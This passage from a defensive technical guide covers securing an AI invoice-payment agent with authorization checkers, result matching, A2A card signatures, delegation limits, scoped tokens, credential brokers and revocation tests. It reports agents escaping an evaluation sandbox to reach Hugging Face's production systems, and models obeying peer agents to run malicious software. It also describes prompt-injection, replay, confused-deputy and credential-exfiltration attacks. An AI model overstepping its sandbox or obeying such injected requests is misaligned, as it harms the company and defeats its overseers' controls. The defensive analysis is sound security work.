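The controller accounts for only part of the results. On AgentDojo, it chose between two finished attempts, each already protected by an existing defence. Those defences let through 5 and 8 attacks when tested separately, so the controller mainly increased the number of completed tasks. There is also little evidence that the results depended on knowing where text came from. On a benchmark of malicious add-on packages, removing the markers that separate trusted from external text changed the score by less than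 one point out of 100.

PROVISO requires considerable resources. Every task in the AgentDojo set-up runs twice in a restorable copy of the environment, and each new setting needs its own labelled outcomes and training. The invoice company would need test copies of its mailbox and payment service. Yan, Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO, and they recommend using it alongside permission controls and human confirmation.

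*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to use explicit rules to stop an agent from going beyond its task through calls that its permissions allow individually. For example, a user asks for free slots in a calendar, and the agent also searches emails and sends a message to reschedule a meeting.

Their checker starts from a grant, a record of what the user has authorised. It takes the type of each action from the tool's declared profile and ignores the agent's description of the action. The agent may use a resource only if the grant covers it or an earlier accepted step produced it. In the second case, the checker confirms the source with a hash of that step's output. A mention of an email thread in some text does not give the agent the right to open it. Each accepted step can narrow the remaining authority but never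 widen it, and later steps cannot build on a refused one.

The checker caught all 1,008 forbidden workflows, while the best simpler method missed 509. The labels came from the same specification as the checker, so this result shows that the code follows the specification, not that the specification is right. A more independent test used plans written by a language model that was given no information about the checker. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden steps it reached (92.8 per cent) and no permitted steps. However, the test excluded cases whose correct answer depended on interpreting free text.

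The checker takes a median of 0.118 milliseconds per step and 0.377 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, excluding any remote database or logging, so speed is not an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks a live agent completes under the checker. The invoice agent would have trouble because the prototype rejects any step whose inputs come from more than one earlier step, and a payment combines an invoice with a supplier record. The company would first have to write a rule for merging the authority of the two.

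### Matching results to requests

A label such as "from the supplier lookup" is of little use if the result answers a question about another supplier. This can happen without any forgery. Suppose the harness crashes while processing two invoices and, on restarting, puts the saved reply for the first order, "delivered", into the context for the second. The agent then pays for goods that have not arrived. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real flaw in MCP's TypeScript SDK that could send correct responses to the wrong client.

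Zhi and colleagues replayed genuine results into the wrong tasks, using eight models, three agent frameworks and seven scenarios. On average, 64.9 per cent of trials ended with a wrong change to the outside system, such as sharing the wrong file. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the choice of framework made little difference. In a comparison on two scenarios, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored every injected instruction but acted on the replayed result every time, so resistance to prompt injection does not guarantee resistance to replay. The rates may overstate the danger in other systems, because the prompt printed for an email task lets the agent act on an approval already in view while its own check is still running.

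The system can block replayed results by giving every call an identifier and delivering a result only to the pending call with the same identifier. In tests with GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, this stopped every replayed result from reaching the model. The rate of wrong outcomes fell from 70–100 per cent to zero, and the gateway refused no legitimate action afterwards. The tests were small, with about ten trials for each set-up.

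Comparing order numbers alone would be a weaker check. It would catch a reply about another order, but a repeated reply about the right order could still lead to a second payment. In the experiments, a check on the object's identity failed in every trial of this kind. Call identifiers don't help when a result arrives properly and then goes out of date, for example because somebody cancels the order an hour later. Zhi and colleagues tested a version number for this case, which changes with the object's state so the gateway can reject an action based on an old version. The payment service can get the same protection by rereading the order's status when it pays.

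### Rules, classifiers and model judges

A deterministic rule gives the same decision on the same facts, however an invoice is worded. If the payment service refuses to pay any account that differs from the one in the supplier's record, rewording the invoice will not change that decision, even after a thousand attempts. This guarantee covers only the facts that the rule uses, and it fails if the record is wrong or a call bypasses the rule.

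Learned checks have measured error rates but no guarantees. A classifier is a model trained to sort calls into safe and unsafe. A model judge is a general language model that receives the call, often with its history, and gives a verdict. Either may misjudge unfamiliar wording, and hidden text in the invoice that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge that reads it.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues compared several checks on 340 unsafe and 367 safe tool calls:

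| Check | Unsafe calls allowed | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, written rules | 167 | 38 |
| WildGuard, general safety classifier | 193 | 38 |
| MCIP, classifier for MCP risks | 80 | 202 |
| TS-Guard, classifier for tool calls | 33 | 20 |
| PROVISO, trained on this benchmark | 1 | 5 |

The written rules did badly here, but AgentSpec ran as released, while PROVISO had learned from 5,769 calls in the same benchmark. A company that writes rules for its own payment service knows much more about which payments are legitimate.

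The best argument for learned checks is that nobody can write a rule for every task. Suppose the invoice agent answers suppliers' questions by email. Ordinary code can check the recipient and search for account numbers, but it cannot reliably detect a promise to extend a contract. A model that reads the reply can detect one. The company could instead allow only fixed templates, but the agent would then be of little use for unusual questions.

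Learned checks can also detect warning signs spread over several steps. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built TRUST-BENCH, a set of 1,970 episodes about tools that may behave well while an agent tries them out and then do harm on the final call. A keyword rule accepted 93.3 per cent of the malicious calls. The best of their trained scorers, which used the history as well as the final call, accepted 4.2 per cent of malicious calls and rejected 5.0 per cent of normal ones. A version given only the arguments of the final call rejected 89.0 per cent of normal calls.

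Those results depended on training for the task. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge without that training, accepted 22.2 per cent of malicious calls and rejected 80.4 per cent of normal ones. On unfamiliar tools, the trained scorer rejected 25.5 per cent of normal calls. Yan, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark fixes the number of trial calls at three and does not include attackers who adapt.

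Even a learned check with a low miss rate should not be the only defence for a payment, because an attacker can keep trying and the bank may not be able to recover the money. The learned check should therefore only add restrictions. It may refuse a call that the rules allow, or send it to a person, but it may not release a call that the rules refuse. APPA, however, lets a model approve exceptions within limits that the company sets beforehand. If the company gives a model that power over payments, it should count everything within those limits as part of the blast radius. No adequate rule exists for the email that might promise a contract, so a person should approve it before it goes out, or a named manager should accept the risk.

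### Tests for the reviewer

As in the payment service test, the tester submits most of these cases directly to the enforcement point, without the model.

| Part | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and schema | Give two amounts in one call; write an amount as "5.000"; add an unknown field | No tool runs |
| Names | Use a supplier name that fits two records | Refusal, with no choice of a nearest match |
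| Scope | During one invoice's task, propose a correct payment for another invoice | Refusal |
| Origin | Take the account number from an email, then from the supplier's record | Refusal, then acceptance |
| Combined data | Draft an email that draws on two suppliers' records | Refusal to send it to either supplier |
| Matching results | Replay a delivery reply from another order, repeat an old reply for this order, then send a fresh one | Only the fresh reply reaches the model |
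| Learned checks | Make the classifier approve everything, then disconnect it | All the refusals above still occur; with the classifier disconnected, no payment runs |

The test includes the amount "5.000" because it means five thousand in much of Europe, but most software parses it as five. The log should record which rule caused each refusal, because a call that fails the schema check doesn't show whether the origin check works.

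The team should also run a month of past invoices through a test copy of the whole system, including the model, and report how many legitimate payments each check refused.

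## When may one agent act on a message from another?

Suppose the invoice agent asks the procurement agent about the pipe fittings, and the reply is "Goods received, pay now." The procurement agent is a peer agent, meaning another agent that sends the invoice agent requests, results or messages. Before the reply influences a payment, the company needs to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the sender was authorized to request payment.

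A digital signature helps the receiver verify who sent a message and whether it was altered. The sender computes the signature from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. A successful check shows that someone holding the procurement agent's key signed this exact message. It doesn't show whether the purchasing department may order payments or whether the goods arrived. If a malicious delivery note has misled the procurement agent's model into giving a false answer, the agent will sign that answer too, and the check will still succeed.

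### Agent cards and their signatures

The two agents might communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents to find and message one another. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, which is a JSON file. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, explains that the card must include the agent's name, skills and network address, but that authentication schemes and signatures are optional. The authentication schemes specify how callers prove who they are. They range from an API key, which is a secret string, to mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

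A publisher who signs a card follows a procedure from the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (2026).

1. The publisher removes the signature field and most fields that merely hold default values.
2. The publisher writes the rest as canonical JSON, with the fields in a fixed order, no spare spaces and only one way to write each number. Otherwise two programs could write the same card differently, and the signature check would fail.
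3. The publisher signs the result together with a header that names the algorithm and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
4. The client puts the card it received into the same canonical form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

Publishers "may" sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but neither step is compulsory. In the agent framework AG2, signing and verifying are separate settings, and developers have to switch on each one, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A company can therefore receive signed cards without checking any of the signatures.

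A client that does check card signatures needs a policy. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, leaves the operator to decide which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when a key or card is revoked. The source of the keys deserves the most attention, because anyone who substitutes a whole card can also make its header point to their own public key, and the signature will then be mathematically valid. The client therefore has to know beforehand which keys belong to the procurement agent. The working group forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but the operator must make sure that the client is notified of revocations.

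Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide from the foundation that now hosts the project, explains that signing a card protects its integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation therefore overstates what signed cards do when it describes them as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare also advises treating the card as untrusted input, since its descriptions can carry a prompt injection into the client's context. The invoice company has only one peer agent, so it can put that agent's address and key in the harness's configuration and keep the card's text away from the model.

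### What A2A leaves open about messages

The signature on a card does not cover the messages that follow, and A2A messages have no standard signature field. The encrypted connection and the credentials sent with each request protect them instead. The procurement agent, as the server, must authenticate every request, but the invoice agent, as the client, "should" verify the server's certificate and is not required to. Because the invoice agent will spend money based on the reply, the company's acceptance criterion should make the certificate check compulsory. If another agent relays the reply, the certificate identifies only that agent.

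The working group also requires the server to check authorisation on every operation, but the boundaries are "defined by each agent's authorization model, not prescribed by the protocol". AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity services for agents, notes that an A2A request has no field naming the operation the caller wants. The receiving agent infers the operation from free text, so ordinary code cannot check the request against a list of permitted operations.

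AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. A caller could declare anything, so the declaration may only narrow the caller's existing permissions, and the receiving agent must refuse any work beyond the declared operation. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

Version 1.0 lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. A client that is itself an agent working for someone else can pause its own task and pass the request upwards until it reaches a person. The request itself grants no permission. Under the working draft that AGNTCY quotes, the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and an agent may not assume that the permission extends to later messages in the same task. The specification recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that needs it, because otherwise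 every agent in the chain might be able to read it.

### How models respond to peer agents

If the protocol does not define who may request what, a company may be relying on the receiving model to recognise an improper request. *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would run malicious software on their host computer when the request came from the user, from a document that the agent retrieved, or from a peer agent that had read such a document. The often-cited rate of 82.4 per cent for peer agents comes from the paper's first version, and the current version has different figures.

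| Source of the request | First version, 17 models | Current version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| User | 7 complied (41.2%) | 17 complied (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 complied (52.9%) | 15 complied (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | 14 complied (82.4%) | 18 complied (100%) |

The 18 models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini; Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Magistral Medium, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Devstral; Llama 3.3 and Llama 4; two sizes of Qwen3; and a version of DeepSeek-R1. All date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates cannot replace testing a model that a company would deploy now.

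The 100 per cent is also a share of models, not attempts. In the current version, Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied once. With so many chances, nearly every model also complied when the user asked, which weakens the best-known finding, that models refuse a user and then obey a peer. Only Llama 4 still does this. Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 all resisted the retrieved document but complied when a peer agent asked.

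Trust in a peer may not explain even these cases. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that it does, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same. But the receiving agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions and return the output. A model with that job might have obeyed a human just as readily.

The type of tool made a clearer difference. When three of the models had a tool meant only for testing network connections, the request from a peer agent failed every time, because the receiving model passed on the network address and dropped the rest of the request. Requests from users and documents still succeeded. With a more flexible tool, which had an option for running other programs, all three models complied with the peer agent again. This supports limiting what the receiving agent's tools can do, however the model treats requests from the sender. The attacks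 that got past CaMeL, described in the previous section, also crossed from one agent to another.

Peer agents can also disclose too much without any attacker. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive data. For example, an agent planning a budget needs only a team's total pay, but the other agent may send names and salaries. They set the second agent's trust in the first to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations whose final output contained more information than the task required.

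Raising trust from the lowest setting to the highest increased the over-exposure rate from 5 to 41 per cent for a GPT model, from 12 to 50 per cent for DeepSeek, from 13 to 56 per cent for Qwen and from 5 to 71 per cent for Llama-3-8B. The experiment's design caused part of this increase, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The study therefore shows what happens when developers relax those controls for a trusted peer, but gives weaker evidence about whether models relax them on their own. Xu and colleagues also report that trust improved task success, but their success figures for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, so the benefit remains unproven.

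At the highest trust setting, splitting the sensitive data among several agents and adding a guardian agent to supervise disclosures both still left over-exposure rates of 36 to 40 per cent in the two models tested. The invoice company can do better with ordinary code because its procurement query is simple. The query can accept only an order number, which leaves no room for a supplier's bank details.

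### The delegation rule

An agent that receives a task from another should be allowed to take an action only if the delegator may take that action, the delegator has passed on the authority to take it, and the task allows it.

*A* = *H* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*

Suppose accounts payable may pay any approved supplier up to 50,000 euros against an open order. It authorizes the invoice agent to make payments of up to 5,000 euros, and the agent's current task is to pay a supplier's invoice for 3,200 euros. The agent may then make only one payment of 3,200 euros, to that supplier and against the order the invoice is for.

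If the invoice agent delegates in turn, *A* replaces *H* in the next calculation, so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. The delegate's own restrictions still apply. Zhang and colleagues' checker applies the same principle to successive steps of a single agent.

The delegation rule matters most when the delegate has more authority than the delegator. Suppose a fraudulent invoice arrives with no purchase order, and the invoice agent asks the procurement agent to create one. The procurement agent is allowed to create orders for its own department. If it uses that authority here, the payment service will find an open order and pay the fraudulent invoice, even though its check worked correctly. Security engineers call a program that lends its authority in this way a confused deputy. The delegation rule blocks the request because the invoice agent is not allowed to create orders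 and so cannot delegate that right.

Specialised agents can still be useful under this restriction. The invoice agent consults the procurement agent because it cannot do the work itself, and the purchasing department can give accounts payable the right to ask for the delivery status of an order. That right then belongs to *H*, and the invoice agent can pass it on. Anything further needs a decision from someone who holds the authority.

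A more serious difficulty is that code can compare sets of actions only if somebody has written them down. AGNTCY notes that a task's objective is usually free prose, which can inform a human approver but gives a payment service nothing to check a call against. The invoice company therefore has to express the task as an order number, a supplier and a maximum amount. It must also build a way to pass these limits from one agent to the next, because A2A does not standardise a credential tied to a task. Token exchange, which the next section covers, can do part of this.

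AGNTCY argues that an agent's authority should be tied to its task, citing an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had to solve a security benchmark. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox and reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for help. Narrower credentials would have reduced what the agents could do with legitimate access but would not have fixed the flaw, so systems need isolation as well as task-specific authority.

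### "Goods received, pay now"

The procurement agent's reply contains a statement and an instruction, and the harness should treat them differently. "Goods received" is evidence about a condition for payment. "Pay now" has no effect, because the purchasing department has no authority over payments and so its agent has none either. The invoice agent already had authority to pay from accounts payable before the reply arrived.

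The evidence may meet the remaining conditions for the 3,200-euro invoice, in which case the agent can propose the payment. If the invoice were for 8,000 euros, a person would still have to approve the payment, however urgent the wording of the reply. Agents should be suspicious of urgent requests even from honest agents. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, unexpected or urgent requests led to over-exposure in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for impersonation attempts, which the models recognised more easily.

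The company can enforce the distinction by requiring the reply in a fixed format, with fields for the order number, the quantity received, the date and the warehouse's delivery record number. The harness discards everything else, including "pay now", before the model reads the result. The payment service can then look up the delivery record by its number. Without that lookup, boundary B3 in the register still fails its test.

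An agent can also repeat the claim it was asked to check. If the invoice agent sends the whole invoice with its question, and the invoice states that the goods arrived on 12 November, the procurement agent may repeat the date as its own finding. The only evidence of delivery is then the supplier's own claim. Restricting the question to an order number prevents this too.

### Tests for messages from peer agents

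The tester needs a test copy of the procurement agent, with its own key and certificate, and a second server that impersonates the agent.

| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | Reply from the second server; offer a card with a valid signature from an unknown key | The harness rejects both before the model reads anything |
| Altered or outdated card | Change one character in a signed card; then revoke the key | Rejection in both cases, the second within a stated time |
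| Valid sender outside its scope | From the test procurement agent, order payment of an 8,000-euro invoice; from the invoice agent, request a new purchase order | No payment without approval; no order |
| Replayed message | Deliver a genuine reply twice, then again after the task has closed | At most one payment |
| Delegation loop | Make the procurement agent answer every question by sending the invoice agent a new task | The harness stops at a set depth and reports the loop; no payment |
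| Genuine reply | Confirm delivery of the right order in the right format | The payment goes through |

The time limit for revocation is necessary because a client may cache a card and keep accepting a withdrawn key until the cached copy expires.

Some messages will repeat even without an attacker. An A2A server may send the same update to a client's web address more than once, so the specification advises clients to handle duplicates safely and to check that each update belongs to a task they created. A harness that matches replies to pending calls, as described in the previous section, already does most of this.

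For the loop test, the harness must keep the count of delegations itself, since a model that writes its own count can reset it. Counting is harder when the chain passes through agents that other departments run, because each harness can track only the agents it exchanges messages with directly. AGNTCY points to a draft internet standard, Transaction Tokens, for carrying an unchangeable record of the call chain within one trust domain. Until the company's agents support such a record, a time limit and a spending limit on each task will at least restrict how long an undetected loop runs and how much it spends.

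## Who is acting, for whom, and with which credentials?

The delegation rule works only if the payment service can identify who is acting and on whose authority. A valid key on a request to pay 3,200 euros doesn't show whether the caller is the invoice agent, a clerk or a thief, or which task the payment belongs to.

### Four identities in one request

A request should identify the principal, the agent software, the running workload and the task separately.

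| Identity | In the invoice example | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The accounts-payable clerk who started the task | That the clerk read the invoice |
| Agent software | The reviewed version of the harness, its settings, tools and model | That this version behaves well |
| Running workload | The copy of the agent now running on a particular server | That nobody has misled its model |
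| Task | Settling one purchase order | That the invoice is genuine |

OpenAI similarly divides agent identity into a bill of materials (a list of the software's components), a runtime identity, a task identifier and, often, client and session identifiers. The runtime identity is a workload identity, a credential that identifies a running program rather than the user it works for.

CoSAI asks for an identity that lasts as long as the agent does and a separate identity for each running copy. These are compatible if the first is a name and the second is a credential that soon expires. For agents that need higher assurance, CoSAI also asks for a signed manifest containing a hash of the code, and a check at run time that the loaded code matches it. This is meant to catch an attacker who swaps the approved model for another while the agent keeps its credentials. The manufacturing company can check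 its own harness this way, but if a provider hosts the model, the company cannot inspect the weights and has to rely on the version name the provider reports.

Sometimes an agent starts a task with no user present, such as when it processes an invoice that arrives at three in the morning. CoSAI distinguishes an agent's own rights from the rights it exercises on behalf of someone else. The night run should use the agent's own rights, with the head of accounts payable as the accountable owner. If a developer stored a clerk's token for these runs instead, the ledger would attribute the payments to a clerk who had not started them.

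An agent's capabilities can also grow while its identity stays the same and nobody reconsiders its authorisation. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity body, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also warns of identities that remain after a company retires an agent. Both risks are reasons to give every agent identity an owner and an expiry date.

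### Why shared credentials destroy accountability

The quickest way to connect the invoice agent would be to give it a clerk's username and password. The ledger would then attribute the agent's payments to the clerk. If a payment turned out to be fraudulent, the clerk could deny making it, and the company would have no record of whether the clerk or the agent did.

The approval rule would fail as well, because an agent with a clerk's credentials could approve its own large payments. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock out the clerk.

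Fisher and Galluzzo criticise this practice in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026. They describe five bad practices, which in the invoice company might look like this:

- Sharing credentials: the clerk gives the agent a password.
- Using static, long-lived credentials: a developer pastes a payment key into a settings file, and it still works three years later.
- Granting broad access: the agent may make any payment that the department may make.
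- Running agents under local user accounts: the agent runs on the clerk's laptop and can open whatever the clerk can open.
- Relying too heavily on human approval: the clerk receives so many requests that clicking "allow" becomes a habit.

NIST drew these practices from public comments and discussions with industry, so the list doesn't show how common each one is. The post's main argument is that none of them is new, and that companies rushing to deploy agents are bringing back mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove.

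The post also warns that an agent with narrow permissions may look for credentials that somebody left unsecured. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems found working credentials this way and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update.

A company can forbid its staff to share passwords with its own agents, but it has less control over its customers' agents. NIST concedes that a business may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

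### One payment, step by step

The company can avoid sharing passwords by issuing tokens. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service to prove what it is allowed to do. With tokens, the 3,200-euro payment might go as follows.

1. The clerk signs in through the company's usual sign-on page. The agent never receives the password. OAuth 2.0, a standard that most large web services support, lets a program obtain limited access on a user's behalf without it.
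2. The clerk selects a purchase order for the agent to settle. The company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, creates a task token. This records the clerk, the agent, the order, the supplier and a maximum of 3,200 euros. The limits come from the purchase order because an attacker may have written the invoice.
3. The harness authenticates itself as a workload. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of specifications for doing this without a stored password. A service on the company's servers checks facts about the running program, such as which software image it started from, and gives it a short-lived certificate or signed token.
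4. The model proposes the payment, and the harness checks the proposal. The harness then sends the task token and its own workload credential to the authorisation server, which returns a payment token. This is token exchange.
5. The harness sends the payment request, the payment token and a fresh signature to the payment service.
6. The payment service checks the token and the signature, compares the request with the limits in the token, and applies its own rules about open orders and bank accounts. If everything matches, it pays and records all four identities.

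The two tokens differ in what a thief could do with them.

| | Task token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The clerk | The clerk |
| Who may use it | The invoice agent | This running copy of the invoice agent |
| Where it works | The authorisation server | The payment service |
| What it permits | Requesting the tokens that this task needs | Paying one supplier up to 3,200 euros against one order |
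| Lifetime | One hour | Two minutes |

The payment token is audience-bound, so only one named service should accept it. If the supplier lookup received the token, the lookup could not use it to query the procurement system. OpenAI recommends the same two stages so that the company can decide what the agent may do before any credential for the payment service exists.

Older OAuth permissions, called scopes, would not be precise enough for step 2. A scope is a short label such as "make payments", and it is the same for a payment of 3,200 euros as for one of 30,000. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension to OAuth, replaces the label with structured data, so the harness can request permission to pay a specific supplier a specific amount against a specific order. These limits apply only if the payment service checks the payment request against that data instead of reading only the scope.

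In step 4, the token exchange standard permits both delegation and impersonation. With delegation, the new token names the clerk as the subject and the invoice agent as the actor. With impersonation, it names only the clerk, so the company again cannot tell from its ledger which of them acted. CoSAI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple operations. The company's acceptance criterion should require delegation for payments, and the payment service should refuse any token from the agent that does not name an actor.

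### Proof of possession

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. With the signature in step 5, holding the token is no longer enough to use it. The signature follows a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP).

The harness generates a private key and a matching public key. When the authorisation server issues the payment token, it includes a hash of the public key. For every request, the harness signs a short proof containing the type of request, the service's address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The payment service verifies the proof with the public key and checks that this key matches the hash in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log lacks the private key, so they cannot make a new proof.

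DPoP has two limitations that matter for payments. First, the proof does not cover the request body, which contains the amount. Someone able to alter a request in transit could change 320 euros to 3,200 without invalidating the proof, and only the limit in the token would restrict the change. Second, DPoP protects against token theft but not against misuse by the rightful holder. If a hostile invoice misleads the model and the harness accepts the proposed call, the harness will still sign the proof.

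Short lifetimes have a similar limit. A thief has at most two minutes to use the payment token, but a compromised harness can request a new one every two minutes for as long as the task is open.

### Which standards are finished

OAuth 2.0, token exchange, RAR and DPoP are published internet standards, and SPIFFE's specifications are published too, so a company could build the six steps today. NIST says the same of tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens in general. Its guidance on managing tokens, NISTIR 8587, was still a draft when the August post appeared.

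The gaps appear when a request travels beyond the first service. After the payment service accepts the request, it calls the ledger and the company's connection to the bank. If it forwarded the payment token, those systems would have to accept a token meant for another service. To avoid this, the Transaction Tokens draft has the first service exchange the incoming token for a short-lived signed record of who started the transaction and what it concerns. The internal services pass that record along unchanged, so the ledger can check that a clerk started the payment and that the invoice agent requested it.

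Two other specifications, which NIST calls emerging, would help when agents cross from one system to another. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends workload identity across different platforms. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets one application use the company's sign-on to access another, such as a supplier database that an outside vendor hosts. OpenAI also cites *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal written specifically for agents, but describes it as an individual draft and not a standard.

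NIST's ten tenets show how much remains to be done. Booth and three co-authors, one of them from the research organisation MITRE, published them on 27 October 2026. As Biometric Update summarises them, they ask companies to:

- treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it;
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable;
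- involve people when the stakes rise;
- separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try;
- record its actions in a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter.

The tenets depend on one another. Preventing a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. The invoice company needs all four to stop its agent from obtaining a purchase order through the procurement agent. A clear delegation record would not help if the procurement system never checked it against a policy.

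NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and says that its project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) aims to close the gap. A reviewer therefore cannot expect a supplier to comply fully with every tenet. It makes more sense to derive from each tenet a criterion that the company can test, and to record an exception where no suitable product exists.

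Galluzzo said at a 2026 conference that standards were much less mature when NIST began the project than they normally are for this kind of work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses to its February concept paper. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments.

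The case for replacing existing identity systems is that they were designed for long-lived accounts and predictable behaviour, while an agent may exist for a few seconds and choose its own steps. The case for adapting them is stronger for the invoice agent, because its steps vary little, one company controls most of the services involved, and the payment token can limit the model's behaviour without anyone having to predict it. Adapting them would be harder for an agent that hires other companies' agents over the open web, because no single authorisation server could issue and revoke all the tokens.

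### Keeping secrets away from the model

Some services will not support any of this. If the supplier lookup accepts only an API key that rarely changes, the company can still use credential isolation, which means keeping keys and tokens where neither the model nor unrelated tools can read them.

The model proposes a lookup with the supplier's name as its only argument. The harness checks the proposal and passes it to a credential broker, a program that runs as a separate process. The broker confirms the harness's workload identity, fetches the key from a protected store, adds it to the outgoing request and sends the request to the one address registered for that key. When the answer returns, the broker removes anything that looks like a credential before the harness adds the result to the context.

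The broker adds the key after the model has proposed the call, so the key doesn't need to appear in the context, the tool's description or the harness's logs. If a hostile invoice contains instructions to reveal the key, the model can't follow them because it doesn't have the key.

In practice, keys leak through less obvious routes. NIST notes that companies often leave them unprotected in configuration files, documentation and logs. A service may return an error message that repeats the request, including the key. A broker that follows redirects may send the key to another address. If the agent has a tool that runs code, that code may be able to read the harness's settings. People can also type secrets into the conversation, especially when an agent asks for them, so MCP's documentation warns against collecting sensitive information through its mechanism for asking users questions.

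Some systems give the model a placeholder, such as SUPPLIER_KEY, and let the broker replace it with the real key. The broker must do so only in the field reserved for the credential. If it replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared, malicious instructions in an invoice could cause the model to write SUPPLIER_KEY in an email to an attacker, and the broker would send the attacker the real key.

A broker holds many secrets in one place, so anyone who takes it over may gain access to every service that the agent uses. It also becomes part of the trusted computing base for every claim about credentials, and when it fails, the agent stops working. These risks are good reasons to keep the broker's code small and to give each agent access to only a few keys. But they are a weak argument for spreading the keys among configuration files instead, because an attacker would then need to find only one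 carelessly made copy.

An agent that cannot read a credential can still misuse the access it provides. For example, if the procurement agent falsely reports a delivery, the authorisation server issues a correct token and the payment service pays, although nobody has stolen or seen a credential. Credential isolation prevents an attacker from taking the agent's access elsewhere and using it at any time without the harness's checks. It does not stop harmful calls that pass those checks, so for these the company depends on the limits in the token and the payment service's own rules.

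### Stopping a task and revoking its authority

A company has to be able to do both, because either one alone leaves something running.

Suppose that at 10:00:00 the authorisation server issues a payment token that expires at 10:02:00. At 10:00:30 somebody notices that the agent is behaving strangely and stops the task. The harness should make no further calls to the model, but one of its processes fails to shut down and still holds the token and the private key. That process can send the payment at any time in the next 90 seconds.

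If the person instead revokes the agent's payment authority but leaves the task running, the agent cannot get new payment tokens. It can still read the mailbox, query the procurement agent and write misleading notes to its memory, because it uses other credentials for those actions. In both cases, a payment that the service accepted at 10:00:20 still goes to the bank. Withdrawing it requires a third operation, cancellation, which the bank might not allow.

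The token's design determines how much can go wrong in those 90 seconds. The payment token covers one order and at most 3,200 euros. If the agent held a one-hour token for any payment of up to 5,000 euros, a process that survived the stop could make payments on all 40 open orders from the earlier example, up to any daily limit the payment service enforced.

A payment service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. It can instead check each token with the authorisation server, which makes revocation almost immediate but stops payments whenever that server is down. The company should probably accept that for payments, but for reading a supplier's record, a two-minute delay in revocation does less harm than an outage.

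Revoking the task token may also leave the payment token valid. The token exchange standard does not link a new token to the one it came from, so the authorisation server has to track which tokens came from which. CoSAI recommends that revoking a delegation also invalidate every delegation below it, either through a central service or by notifying each system. If the invoice agent has passed part of its authority to the procurement agent, the revocation therefore has to reach a system that another department runs.

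OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue, and then to verify that downstream work has stopped. The company running the agent can revoke access this narrowly only if each task has its own token, because revoking one key shared by all invoices would cut off the whole agent.

### Tests for identity and credentials

The tester needs test copies of the authorisation server, the broker and the payment service, as well as a second workload with its own identity.

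| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret | Give the broker a unique invented key for the supplier lookup; run ordinary invoices, invoices that ask for credentials, and calls that cause errors; search for the key | The supplier lookup received the key; it appears nowhere in the context, tool descriptions, logs, memory or outgoing messages |
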